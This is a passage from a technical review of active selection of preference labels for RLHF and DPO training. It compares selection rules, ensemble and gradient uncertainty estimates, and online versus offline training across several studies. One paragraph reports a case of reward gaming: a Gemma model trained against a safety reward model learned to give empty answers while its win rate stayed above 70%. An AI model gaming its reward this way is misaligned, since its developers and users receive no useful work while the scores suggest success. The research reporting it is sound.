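Smaller batches improved D-optimal selection, while the other rules showed no clear trend. The D-optimal formula depends on the current features and predicted probabilities, so it probably benefits from frequent retraining, which took only a few minutes. But collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 125 takes 80 rounds, and the labelling contract that Lambert describes would allow only five or six rounds. A simulated labeller answers at once, so the experiment doesn't account for the time spent waiting for labels.

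Including comparisons between answers to different prompts also helped in most cases, especially with predictive entropy. A reward model can make these comparisons easily because it gives every response a score, but a person may struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof. The reward model's judgement may not mean much either if it was trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, because that training doesn't determine how answers to different prompts compare. The benefit may therefore shrink or disappear with human labellers.

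### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze and colleagues used a much more varied pool. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses for the judge to compare. After every 64 prompts, the team retrained an ensemble of 20 small networks, which predicted the rewards of new responses.

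The team then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on each finished dataset with DPO and tested each resulting model on four benchmarks. These measure school mathematics (GSM8K), following precise instructions (IFEval), avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and the quality of chat answers as rated by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the starting model averaged 0.506 on the four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

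| Selection rule | Average scores of winner and loser (1 to 5) | Mean gain on four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 and 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.7 and 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 and 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 and 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.8 and 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
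| DeltaUCB | 4.7 and 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (no judge) | 4.5 and 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of learning about a set of options by comparing them two at a time. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of beating any other, and pairs it with the response it is least certain to beat.

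The team designed double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB to find pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB sets one response's reward to the top of its plausible range and the other's to the bottom, and picks the pair with the most lopsided prediction. Comparing the best response with the worst produces an even larger gap, but the judge has to score all 30 responses to find them.

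All three bandit rules did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, while the two gap rules gained more than twice as much as random selection. The judge's scores suggest that Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did poorly because they found excellent responses but paired them with others that were almost as good, which left DPO little contrast to learn from. Infomax chose responses from small, older models unusually often, because their quality was erratic and therefore uncertain. Its pairs were slightly better than random ones for training a reward model, which is closer to the rule's purpose.

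Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in the 2024 experiment but one of the worst here, probably in large part because the reward models were trained for different purposes. In 2024, the reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses from a single model, so comparisons between good responses of similar quality were useful training data. With the varied pool, training on such comparisons gives the reward model few examples of poor responses, which may explain its low score on RewardBench 2.

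Melikidze and colleagues didn't test D-optimal selection, which Shen and colleagues found better than the largest-gap rule when responses came from one language model at a time. So it is unclear which of the successful rules would be best for a reward model trained on the varied pool.

### How far the saving extends

According to Melikidze and colleagues, active selection can match or beat other methods with one-sixth of the data. This figure applies to fine-tuning, where language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the two gap rules did better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by a bandit rule. A reward model needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match one trained on the complete dataset without active selection, a saving of only about a third.

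Even the saving of a third is uncertain. In five repeated runs with different seeds, the two gap rules gained an average of 0.277 and 0.282 on RewardBench 2, about the same as the 0.278 in the table for random selection. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect luck. The team tried up to 12 settings for each active rule and kept those with the best benchmark results, while random selection has none to tune. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.025, so the best of 12 equally good settings could easily score 0.04 above their average by chance. The repeated runs may also have used settings chosen for fine-tuning. On three other collections of prompts, the gap rules' advantage for reward models ranged from −0.012 to +0.040.

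The advantage for fine-tuning is more robust. Over the five repeated runs, the gap rules produced average gains of 0.114 and 0.101, still about twice the gain from random pairs. They also beat random selection by 0.047 to 0.068 on all three other collections.

The gap rules' lead depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, random pairs gained 0.166, compared with 0.181 and 0.175 for the gap rules. Random selection took a large dataset to reach that gain, so the gap rules still needed fewer labels. But a developer who already had 60,000 random pairs would have gained more by switching from DPO to SimPO than by using a better selection rule, although most of the gain from switching algorithms came from AlpacaEval 2.

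The gap rules also need some bad answers to choose from. In a separate test, double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.112 with all 30 models in the pool and 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest, but only 0.017 with the 15 largest. A developer whose candidate responses all come from strong models may therefore see little benefit.

The label count leaves out two other resources the team used. The ensemble used features from Skywork Reward V2, a reward model that was already trained. In a specialised field without such a model, the first rounds of selection would probably be less accurate. The team also generated 30 responses to every prompt, about 1.8 million in total, which took around 600 GPU hours, whereas random selection needs only two responses per prompt.

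### What a label adds when the winner is obvious

The success of the gap rules is puzzling because they favour pairs with a predictable winner. A person's answer adds very little information for these pairs, since a developer could almost always fill in the label without asking.

DPO can still learn from such a pair because it doesn't start with what the ensemble has learned. At the start of training, the language model is usually identical to DPO's reference model, so every response scores zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of winning. DPO needs two clearly different responses and the correct winner, but a person needn't pick the winner.

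DeltaQwen picks the winner by model size. For every prompt, the response from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 counts as the winner and the response from the 0.6-billion-parameter version as the loser, without anyone judging either. Melikidze and colleagues included this method as a baseline, and with DPO it achieved the largest gain in their table. Much of its lead came from AlpacaEval 2. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, it gained 0.077, compared with 0.083 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.036 for random pairs. On those three benchmarks, pairs without individual labels were about as useful as the best labelled pairs.

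The idea comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although neither was stronger than the model being trained. The trained model matched Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time, on 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, but used responses from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them.

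The direction of the labels still matters a great deal. In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, a model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer before training. They then applied DPO to pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, and the average rose to 81. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed. The order had to be correct, but it was the same for every pair, so one decision about the whole dataset replaced thousands of separate judgements. The rise to 81 also shows a risk of this approach, because the model went far beyond anything in its training data and turned nearly every word into a heading.

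DeltaQwen was much worse for training reward models. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.100, compared with 0.278 for random pairs labelled by the judge. DeltaQwen always compares the same two models, so a reward model could fit its training data by recognising the larger model's style. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to this lack of variety. Because the two datasets differ in variety as well as in labelling, the comparison doesn't show that individual labels matter more for reward models. A cleaner test would keep the varied pairs chosen by a gap rule and replace the judge's labels with the ensemble's own predictions. If the resulting reward model were just as good, the judge's labels would have added little.

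Model size can also substitute for a label only if larger models give better answers by the standard being measured. This is usually true of school mathematics. Model size is much less useful for judging which of two competent answers follows a company's policy on medical advice, or which one a grieving reader would find kinder. Human labels probably add most on questions like these, where a reward model can't easily predict the better answer, but a rule that selects pairs with large gaps would tend to exclude them.

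### Choosing prompts and the length of each comparison

Developers can also look for large gaps when they choose prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generated five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to predict the winner of every possible pair. With $n$ responses and a predicted probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$, their measure is

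$$\text{preference variance}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\hat p_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

It is zero if all responses are equally good, and approaches 0.25 if every pair has a clear winner. Unlike ensemble variance, it comes from one model's predictions for many pairs, so a high value doesn't mean the reward model is uncertain.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most proportional to the cube root of its preference variance, so a prompt with almost no variance can't change the language model much. But the bound falls slowly. Reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.001 lowers it by a factor of only about six. A high variance also doesn't guarantee a large update, because the bound is only an upper limit.

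To test preference variance, researchers trained language models on half the prompts in a dataset, using a reward model to label the best and worst responses. On AlpacaEval 2, models trained on the half with the highest preference variance scored 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than models trained on a random half, after an adjustment for answer length. The comparison covered two language models and two datasets.

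They report a larger saving with the labels that come with the UltraFeedback dataset. Training on the top tenth of prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They call these labels human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data scored by an AI judge. The experiment also has no random tenth for comparison, so the result could be due to choosing good prompts or to the full dataset being larger than necessary.

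In simulated robotics, clip length mattered more than which clips the labeller saw. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained agents from the preferences of two scripted labellers with conflicting goals, such as moving fast and saving energy. Selecting the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed, the ratio Christiano and colleagues had used, gave only a modest gain over random pairs.

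Changing the clip length had a larger effect. With 300 comparisons per labeller, clips of 1 or 35 time steps led to faster progress at first, but clips of 50 steps gave better results in the end. A scripted labeller can judge a long clip as quickly as a short one, so the experiment doesn't show which length is best per hour of human time. The extra time people need for longer clips may be small, since team members who labelled 50-step clips in a separate trial took less than nine seconds per comparison.

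## Simulated tests of selection while the language model is being trained

In the fine-tuning experiments described so far, researchers assembled a complete dataset before training the language model on it. In online training, each label also affects the responses that labellers compare later, so a well-chosen comparison could help repeatedly. But the model's new responses might be so informative that any two of them make a useful comparison.

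Two papers, both using only simulated labellers, reach opposite conclusions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that online training combined with active selection needed less than a tenth of the labels that offline training needed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online training throughout and found that selected pairs had no consistent advantage over random ones.

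### The method behind the tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Their simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Like the simulator in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, it drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The 200,000 training prompts covered topics such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and each got one label.

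The method works through the prompts in rounds of 64.

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt. It samples each token from the five most likely ones, so that the responses vary.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts the labeller's choice for each of the 120 possible pairs of responses. The pair with the highest variance across the 100 predictions goes to the labeller.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 new labels, and so does each member of the ensemble.
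4. The language model takes a training step on the same prompts. It uses the labelled pair, and also the pair made up of the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
5. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, which nobody labels. It trains on the highest-scoring response against the lowest, and on the second-highest against the second-lowest.

Step two uses the same selection rule as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, but with 100 ensemble members instead of three. Training 100 separate 9-billion-parameter reward models would be impractical, so the members share one large network and differ only in small networks on top, which add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member has one small network that keeps its random starting weights and another that learns to correct for it. The corrections cancel out the random networks' outputs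 where labels are plentiful, so the members disagree mainly where labels are scarce.

For a prompt asking whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". Only a choice between the answers in the second pair would give the reward model information about which answer is right.

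The labels never train the language model directly. When the method compares response $y$ with response $y'$, it raises or lowers the probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$\hat p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant called the affirmative nudge. Each pair counts in both orders. If the prediction is 70%, the two responses get signals of $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ without the nudge. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, they get $+0.25$ and $-0.15$.

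The nudge prevents a common failure of online training, in which the model improves for a while and then rapidly gets worse. Going back to an earlier version of the model or lowering the learning rate also avoided the decline, but both gave a lower final win rate. The team doesn't explain why the nudge works. One possibility is that lowering the probability of a bad response doesn't determine which other text becomes more likely, so many such steps could push the model toward even worse text. With the nudge, steps that raise probabilities outweigh steps that lower them.

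The team measured progress by win rate, the average probability that the simulated labeller prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. On 1,000 prompts kept out of training, the method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline training with 200,000. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

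The effect is large, but it has only been measured with one simulated labeller, which also judged the results. The paper reports no separate test of the model's abilities. The team chose to describe only the main elements of their algorithms, without enough detail for others to reproduce them.

### How much comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares two methods that differ in many ways. The paper also tests two intermediate methods, which help separate the effect of online training from that of selection.

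| Method | Model that writes the labelled responses | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random |
| Periodic | Model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Model updated after every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 responses |
| Online with selection | Model updated after every 64 labels | Highest-variance pair from 16 responses |

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and online training with selection did best. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and selection "each offer enormous gains in data efficiency". They plot learning curves for all four methods, but they give the number of labels saved only for online training with selection compared with offline training. That tenfold saving combines both effects, so the share due to selection is smaller. The two savings multiply, so if online training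 with random pairs had needed 50,000 labels to match 200,000 offline labels, for example, online training would account for a factor of 4 and selection for a factor of 2.5.

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of selection quite well. Both methods generate 16 responses, update after every 64 labels and train the language model on the same kinds of pairs. The version with selection also uses a reward model with a more complex final part, but the team found that this part didn't help the other methods.

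Offline and online training differ in more than when the labels are collected. Offline training updates the language model with one random pair of responses per prompt, while the online methods also use the best and worst of 16 responses and add the nudge. Some of the apparent benefit of collecting labels online may come from these changes. They take more computing time but need no extra labels, so a developer could try them with an existing set of labels.

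Periodic training is the closest of the three alternatives to the labelling contract Lambert describes, in which labels are delivered over several weeks. But its first 25,600 labels are all for comparisons between responses from the starting model, so at 20,000 labels it is still the same as offline training. The full method takes more than 300 rounds to collect 20,000 labels, so a developer using human labellers would need a standing group who can judge each round's 64 comparisons at short notice.

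### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels used with their method would match a billion offline labels. They fitted a curve of the same form to the results of each method:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ is the number of labels at which the win rate passes 50%, where the trained model is level with the starting one. The exponent $b$ determines how quickly the shortfall from a 100% win rate shrinks. Ten times as many labels reduce the shortfall by about a fifth if $b$ is 0.1, and by more than a third if $b$ is 0.2.

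Suppose the fitted exponents are $b_s$ with selection and $b_o$ for offline training. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to

$$n^{\,b_s/b_o-1}.$$

A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $b_s$ is about 2.2 times $b_o$. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. If the ratio were 1.8 and the saving at 20,000 labels were still tenfold, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold.

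The projection also extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the experiment's 200,000 training prompts. The formula assumes that offline training would keep approaching a perfect win rate, even though all the offline labels compare responses from the starting model. If offline training levels off instead, no number of offline labels would match the full method. The projection does suggest that the advantage was still growing when the data ended, which is more informative than the figure of 1,000.

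### Random and selected pairs in online DPO

Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO. They tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The simulated labellers included a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, two stronger reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. Their listed settings imply roughly 10,000 labels per run.

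The selection rule, called the APL rule in this section, comes from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It first keeps the prompts for which the language model's answers have the highest predictive entropy. Among the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's scores, which come from the language model itself. In the random baseline, the current model also wrote the responses, but the researchers drew the pairs at random.

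Oh and colleagues report average win rates over three runs for 27 combinations of task, labeller and model. Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of them and selected pairs in 10, but many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 labellers, though, selected pairs did worse than random ones in all six comparisons, by between 3 and 19 percentage points. The largest gap was for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones, and each figure varied by only about one point between runs. The 7-billion-parameter model, labelled by the full GPT-5, reached 54.7% with random pairs but only 49.0% with selected ones, and the latter was no better than its win rate before training.

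Selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds on one GPU, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. If the GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle, which is much more than an AI label. A human label costs a dollar or more, so human labelling would cost much more than the extra time even if each cycle produced only one label. For human labelling, the lower win rates are therefore a stronger argument against the rule than the computing time.

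### Runs that collapsed

Oh and colleagues found one possible benefit of selection when they used seven standard benchmarks to test whether each model had kept its general abilities after training. When Gemma-2B was trained on the harmlessness task with labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points with random pairs but rose by 0.1 points with selected pairs. With labels from DeBERTa, it fell by 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with selected pairs.

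The runs behind these averages varied widely. The 9.6-point loss had a standard deviation of 15.9, as would happen if one of the three runs had lost about 28 points and the other two almost nothing. In these settings, selection seems to have prevented a rare, severe drop rather than a steady decline.

The protection didn't extend to every task. On instruction following with Skywork, the 8-billion-parameter reward model, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with both random and selected pairs. With DeBERTa as the labeller, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 9.4 points with selected pairs but gained 1.1 with random ones. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. If each of these losses came from a single bad run, the methods differ by only three bad runs, out of 81 runs for each method, which could easily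 be chance.

Win rates don't reveal such collapses. In one series of checks on Gemma-2B with the Beaver labeller, responses initially averaged 206 characters. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. The safety model scored the empty responses well because they were harmless. A human labeller would have noticed the blank answers immediately. A win rate from one simulator is therefore incomplete evidence for the tenfold saving, although Google DeepMind's simulator covered general quality and was a much stronger model.

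### What each study used as its baseline

The two main results conflict less than they appear to. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues used online training on both sides of their comparison. The matching comparison in Asghari and colleagues' work is between their two online methods. Selection also did better there, but by less than tenfold, so the remaining disagreement is about a smaller effect.

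ADPO, the language model method that Ji and colleagues built alongside their theory, uses existing datasets with fixed responses. During DPO training, it uses a pair's label from the dataset only if the model gives the two responses similar scores. For the other pairs, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. With one 7-billion-parameter model it used 16,000 labels instead of 62,000, and with another it used 3,652 instead of 6,751. Both models had a higher average score on three benchmarks than with ordinary DPO. In chat tests judged by GPT-4 models, the first did slightly worse than with ordinary DPO and the second did better.

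A comparison with the full dataset can't show what selection contributed, because the extra labels may have added almost nothing. In the first version of the paper, Ji and colleagues also measured ordinary DPO's average score on six benchmarks partway through training.

| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
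| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

Stopping early saved over 40% of the labels and lowered the score by 0.06 points. Without pseudo-labels, ADPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO with fewer labels. The gain therefore came from training on the model's own confident predictions, and choosing uncertain pairs for labelling added no measurable benefit.

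Pseudo-labels also lowered the score on the school mathematics test GSM8K, from 29.7 with ordinary DPO to 28.5, although they raised the score on TruthfulQA from 41.9 to 45.5. When the team set the threshold so that the method needed only 16,000 labels, the mathematics score fell to 20.4, well below the untrained model's 27.9. The revised paper's benchmark average covers only three of the original six tests, the three on which ADPO had beaten ordinary DPO.

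### When confident predictions make useful labels

ADPO selects pairs for labelling when the gap in DPO's scores is small, while the APL rule selects pairs with a large gap, on the reasoning that confident mistakes are worth correcting. If the model scores one response three points above the other, a label that agrees gives a training step about a tenth as strong as for an evenly scored pair, and a label that disagrees gives one nearly twice as strong. The APL rule therefore works well only if the model is confidently wrong about many of the selected pairs.

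*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* tested the method on two models with about 0.8 billion parameters, one completing film reviews and the other summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. In each round, the method selected 128 pairs and the researchers retrained the model on all the labels so far. Over nine runs, selecting the pairs with the largest gaps in predicted reward raised the win rate by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points over random selection. The selected batches contained many pairs for which the model had confidently predicted the wrong winner.

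The large-gap rule's advantage varied with the number of labels. With 128 labels there was no clear difference, because the first batch comes from a model that has learned nothing about the labeller's preferences. On film reviews, it led by 82% to 76% with 256 labels, but by only 90% to 88% with 768. On summaries, its lead grew to four points by 512 labels, where the experiment ended. Adding the entropy step, as Oh and colleagues did, gave inconsistent results, and the paper recommends using the gap alone. The entropy score is also summed over an answer's tokens, so it tends to favour prompts that lead to long answers.

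In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that the large-gap approach failed on newer models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it did well in the first round but ended up worse than random selection. They suggest that the model's confident predictions were often wrong at first, so the labels corrected them, but that most were right later, so the labels taught the model little. This might also explain the poor results with GPT-5 labellers, though Oh and colleagues didn't report how often the selected predictions were wrong.

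This seems to contradict ActiveUltraFeedback because the two methods measure gaps differently. In ActiveUltraFeedback, pairs with large gaps were the best training data for DPO, but a separate ensemble predicted those gaps, and the language model hadn't yet learned which response was better. Under the APL rule, the gap is computed from the model being trained, so a large gap often means that the model has already learned which response is better.

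### Better estimates of uncertainty

Lin and colleagues' own rule doesn't depend on confident mistakes. It asks how differently the two responses would change the language model's weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of DPO's score for one response minus the gradient for the other, and let $V$ be the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g}.$$

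This score has the same form as the width of a confidence interval in a linear reward model, but uses gradients in place of fixed features. Pairs similar to those already chosen get a low score. The method updates $V$ after each choice, even within a batch, which helps it avoid choosing near-duplicates.

Full gradients would be too large to store, so the team computed them for a small set of added weights and compressed each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule favoured short answers without this correction.

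In each round, the method chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length, and the labellers were reward models trained on human choices. The method produced higher average rewards than random selection with all three language models, which had 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters. As in Google DeepMind's experiment, the labeller also scored the results. The comparison with random selection is fair because both methods used fresh responses. Das and colleagues' method kept its original responses, which makes the comparison with it unfair, since part of its disadvantage may come from the lack of online training.

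Asghari and colleagues used an ensemble, and Lin and colleagues used gradients, to estimate what the model hadn't yet learned. DPO's score gap is a worse measure because it shows only how strongly the model favours one response over the other. Asghari and Lin's teams both found consistent gains over random pairs, which suggests that Oh and colleagues' result applies to their selection rule more than to active selection in general. Oh and colleagues themselves list the use of a single rule as a limitation.

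A selection rule can also measure uncertainty well but choose comparisons that don't reduce it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses methods that favour responses whose rewards are uncertain relative to a reference response. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference is the best one. The method favours the other two because it is uncertain how they compare with the reference. But it samples both responses in each comparison from the updated model, so it keeps comparing the two inferior responses with each other, and these labels never resolve the uncertainty about how either compares with the reference.

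Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, one such method stays well short of the best possible result for a number of rounds that grows exponentially. Their formula gives about 11,000 rounds if the largest possible reward is ten times the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Their remedy is to take one response from the current model and one from the previous version. Asghari and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by scoring the pair directly, but it can only choose among the 16 responses that the language model wrote.

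### Learning with and without a reward model

The separate reward model may explain another part of the difference. In DPO, a label trains the language model only on the pair it belongs to, whereas in Asghari and colleagues' method it improves a reward model that then scores many other responses. About three-quarters of the pairs that train their language model have no label of their own.

A reward model also lets developers use different pairs for different purposes. In ActiveUltraFeedback, uncertain pairs suited a reward model better than they suited DPO. A developer using online DPO has to find pairs that serve both purposes. Asghari and colleagues send uncertain pairs to the labeller and train the language model mostly on pairs with large predicted gaps. Their best version of online training without a reward model did better than offline training but was not competitive with the version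 that had one.

The five studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation can be isolated.

| Study | Size of language models | Labels per run | What the rule looks for | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 9 billion | Up to 200,000 | Disagreement among 100 reward predictions | Offline and online training with random pairs | Over tenfold saving against offline, and better than online with random pairs |
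| Oh and colleagues | 1.7 to 7 billion | About 10,000 | High entropy, then large DPO gap | Random pairs, online | No consistent gain |
| *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* | 0.8 billion | Up to 768 | High entropy, large DPO gap, or both | Random pairs, fresh responses each round | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher with large gaps |
| Ji and colleagues | 7 billion | 3,652 to 32,000 | Small DPO gap, with pseudo-labels elsewhere | All labels in a fixed dataset | Similar or better scores with about half the labels or fewer |
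| Lin and colleagues | 2 to 7 billion | 50 per round | Gradients unlike those of earlier pairs | Random pairs, fresh responses each round | Higher average reward |

The benefit of selection didn't consistently rise or fall with the labelling budget. Selection helped with a few hundred labels and with tens of thousands, but not in the experiments with about 10,000. The film-review results suggest that it may still be more useful with small budgets, because random selection then has fewer chances to cover the important cases.

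The evidence on model size is also inconclusive. Oh and colleagues argue that modern models learn so much before preference training that almost any fresh comparison can steer them. Lin and colleagues also observe that selection methods tend to differ less in larger models. Yet the largest model in the table has the largest reported saving. A more direct test would compare the ensemble rule, the gradient rule and random selection in the same online system, with and without a reward model, but none of the five studies did this.

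### Whether selected labels can be reused

Developers often train several models on the labels they buy, and selection may make those labels less useful for later models. Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different sets of example answers, then trained each copy on the same three sets of comparisons. The set that gave the best win rate for one copy gave the worst for the other.

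They see this as a reason to choose data with the model being trained instead of a separate one. It also means that a batch chosen for the current model could be a poor match for a later one. Online training adds to the problem because its labels compare responses that a later model may never generate. A developer who expects to reuse labels should therefore measure the savings across all the models that will learn from them, and could also label some random pairs to keep the dataset broad.

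## Tests with labels from real people

Testing selection rules with live labellers is expensive because each rule selects different comparisons, and people have to judge them all. Researchers can avoid most of this cost by replaying labels people have already given. They hide the labels in an existing dataset, reveal only those each rule selects, and train a reward model on them. All four experiments described here used replay. Three used labels from earlier projects. In the fourth, the team recruited six people and collected all their answers before running any selection rule. Active selection clearly beat random selection in only one of the four experiments.

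### An ensemble tested on human judgements of summaries

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested three selection rules on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. One rule preferred predictions near 50%, another preferred high ensemble variance, and a third picked a random member of the ensemble and followed its predictions of reward. Each rule chose 4,096 labels from a pool of 92,858 to train a reward model with 417 million parameters. For each label, the rule scored 16 random comparisons and took the highest-scoring one. Over five random seeds, none of the rules did significantly better than random selection on either Reddit or news summaries.

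To find out why, Gleave and Irving checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where their predictions were worst. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated labeller whose exact probabilities they knew. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was only 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained language model.

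Human mistakes can't explain this weak correlation, since a model gave the labels in that check. The same ensemble might have failed to beat random selection with simulated labels too, so the experiment is only weak evidence that human labelling caused the failure. Asghari and colleagues' ensemble, which also shared a single pre-trained network, did beat random selection, but it had 100 members, each with a fixed random network to keep it different from the others.

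A modest saving in labels would also probably have been too small to detect, because the experiment left little room for a gain. Even after training on the whole dataset, a reward model of this size agreed with the labellers on only 61.8% of test comparisons (±3 points), compared with 50% by chance.

### The same methods with simulated and human labels

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested selection on a simulated maze, where an agent used comparisons of recorded movements to learn which spot to reach. Six people each judged 100 random pairs of movements. The researchers collected these answers in advance because they couldn't retrain the ensemble of reward models fast enough between questions. They then trained reward models on 15 answers, chosen at random or by a selection rule.

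The table rescales the results so that an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an agent trained on the maze's true reward scores 100.

| Who gave the labels | Random | Ensemble disagreement | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated labeller | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Six people, average of separate runs | 83 | 81 | 80 |
| Six people, answers pooled | 87 | 87 | 65 |

Ensemble disagreement had a large advantage over random selection with the simulated labeller but none with people. Random selection did better for four of the six people, about as well for one and worse for one. Shin and colleagues suggest that 100 answers were too few to choose from. But the pooled answers offered 40 candidates for every label used, four times the ratio in Christiano and colleagues' work, and the two methods still tied. Differing values are also an unlikely explanation, because all six people were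 teaching the same goal. The study was a pilot, so the differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, made a larger comparison on 12 tasks with simulated robots and mazes. They tried five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including an ensemble, and used expected information gain to select 60 comparisons per run. With a simulated labeller that picked the worse clip about 5 to 15% of the time, selection significantly beat random choice for three of the five methods. They then ran the test on labels that the *Uni-RLHF* project (2023) had collected from crowdworkers, with five seeds per task, and none of the five methods did better with selection than with random choice.

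None of the methods fitted the crowd's labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which methods designed for a single labeller can't represent. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish differing preferences from careless answers. Running it on one crowdworker's labels at a time would help, if each person had labelled enough clips.

### A gain on Anthropic's dialogue data

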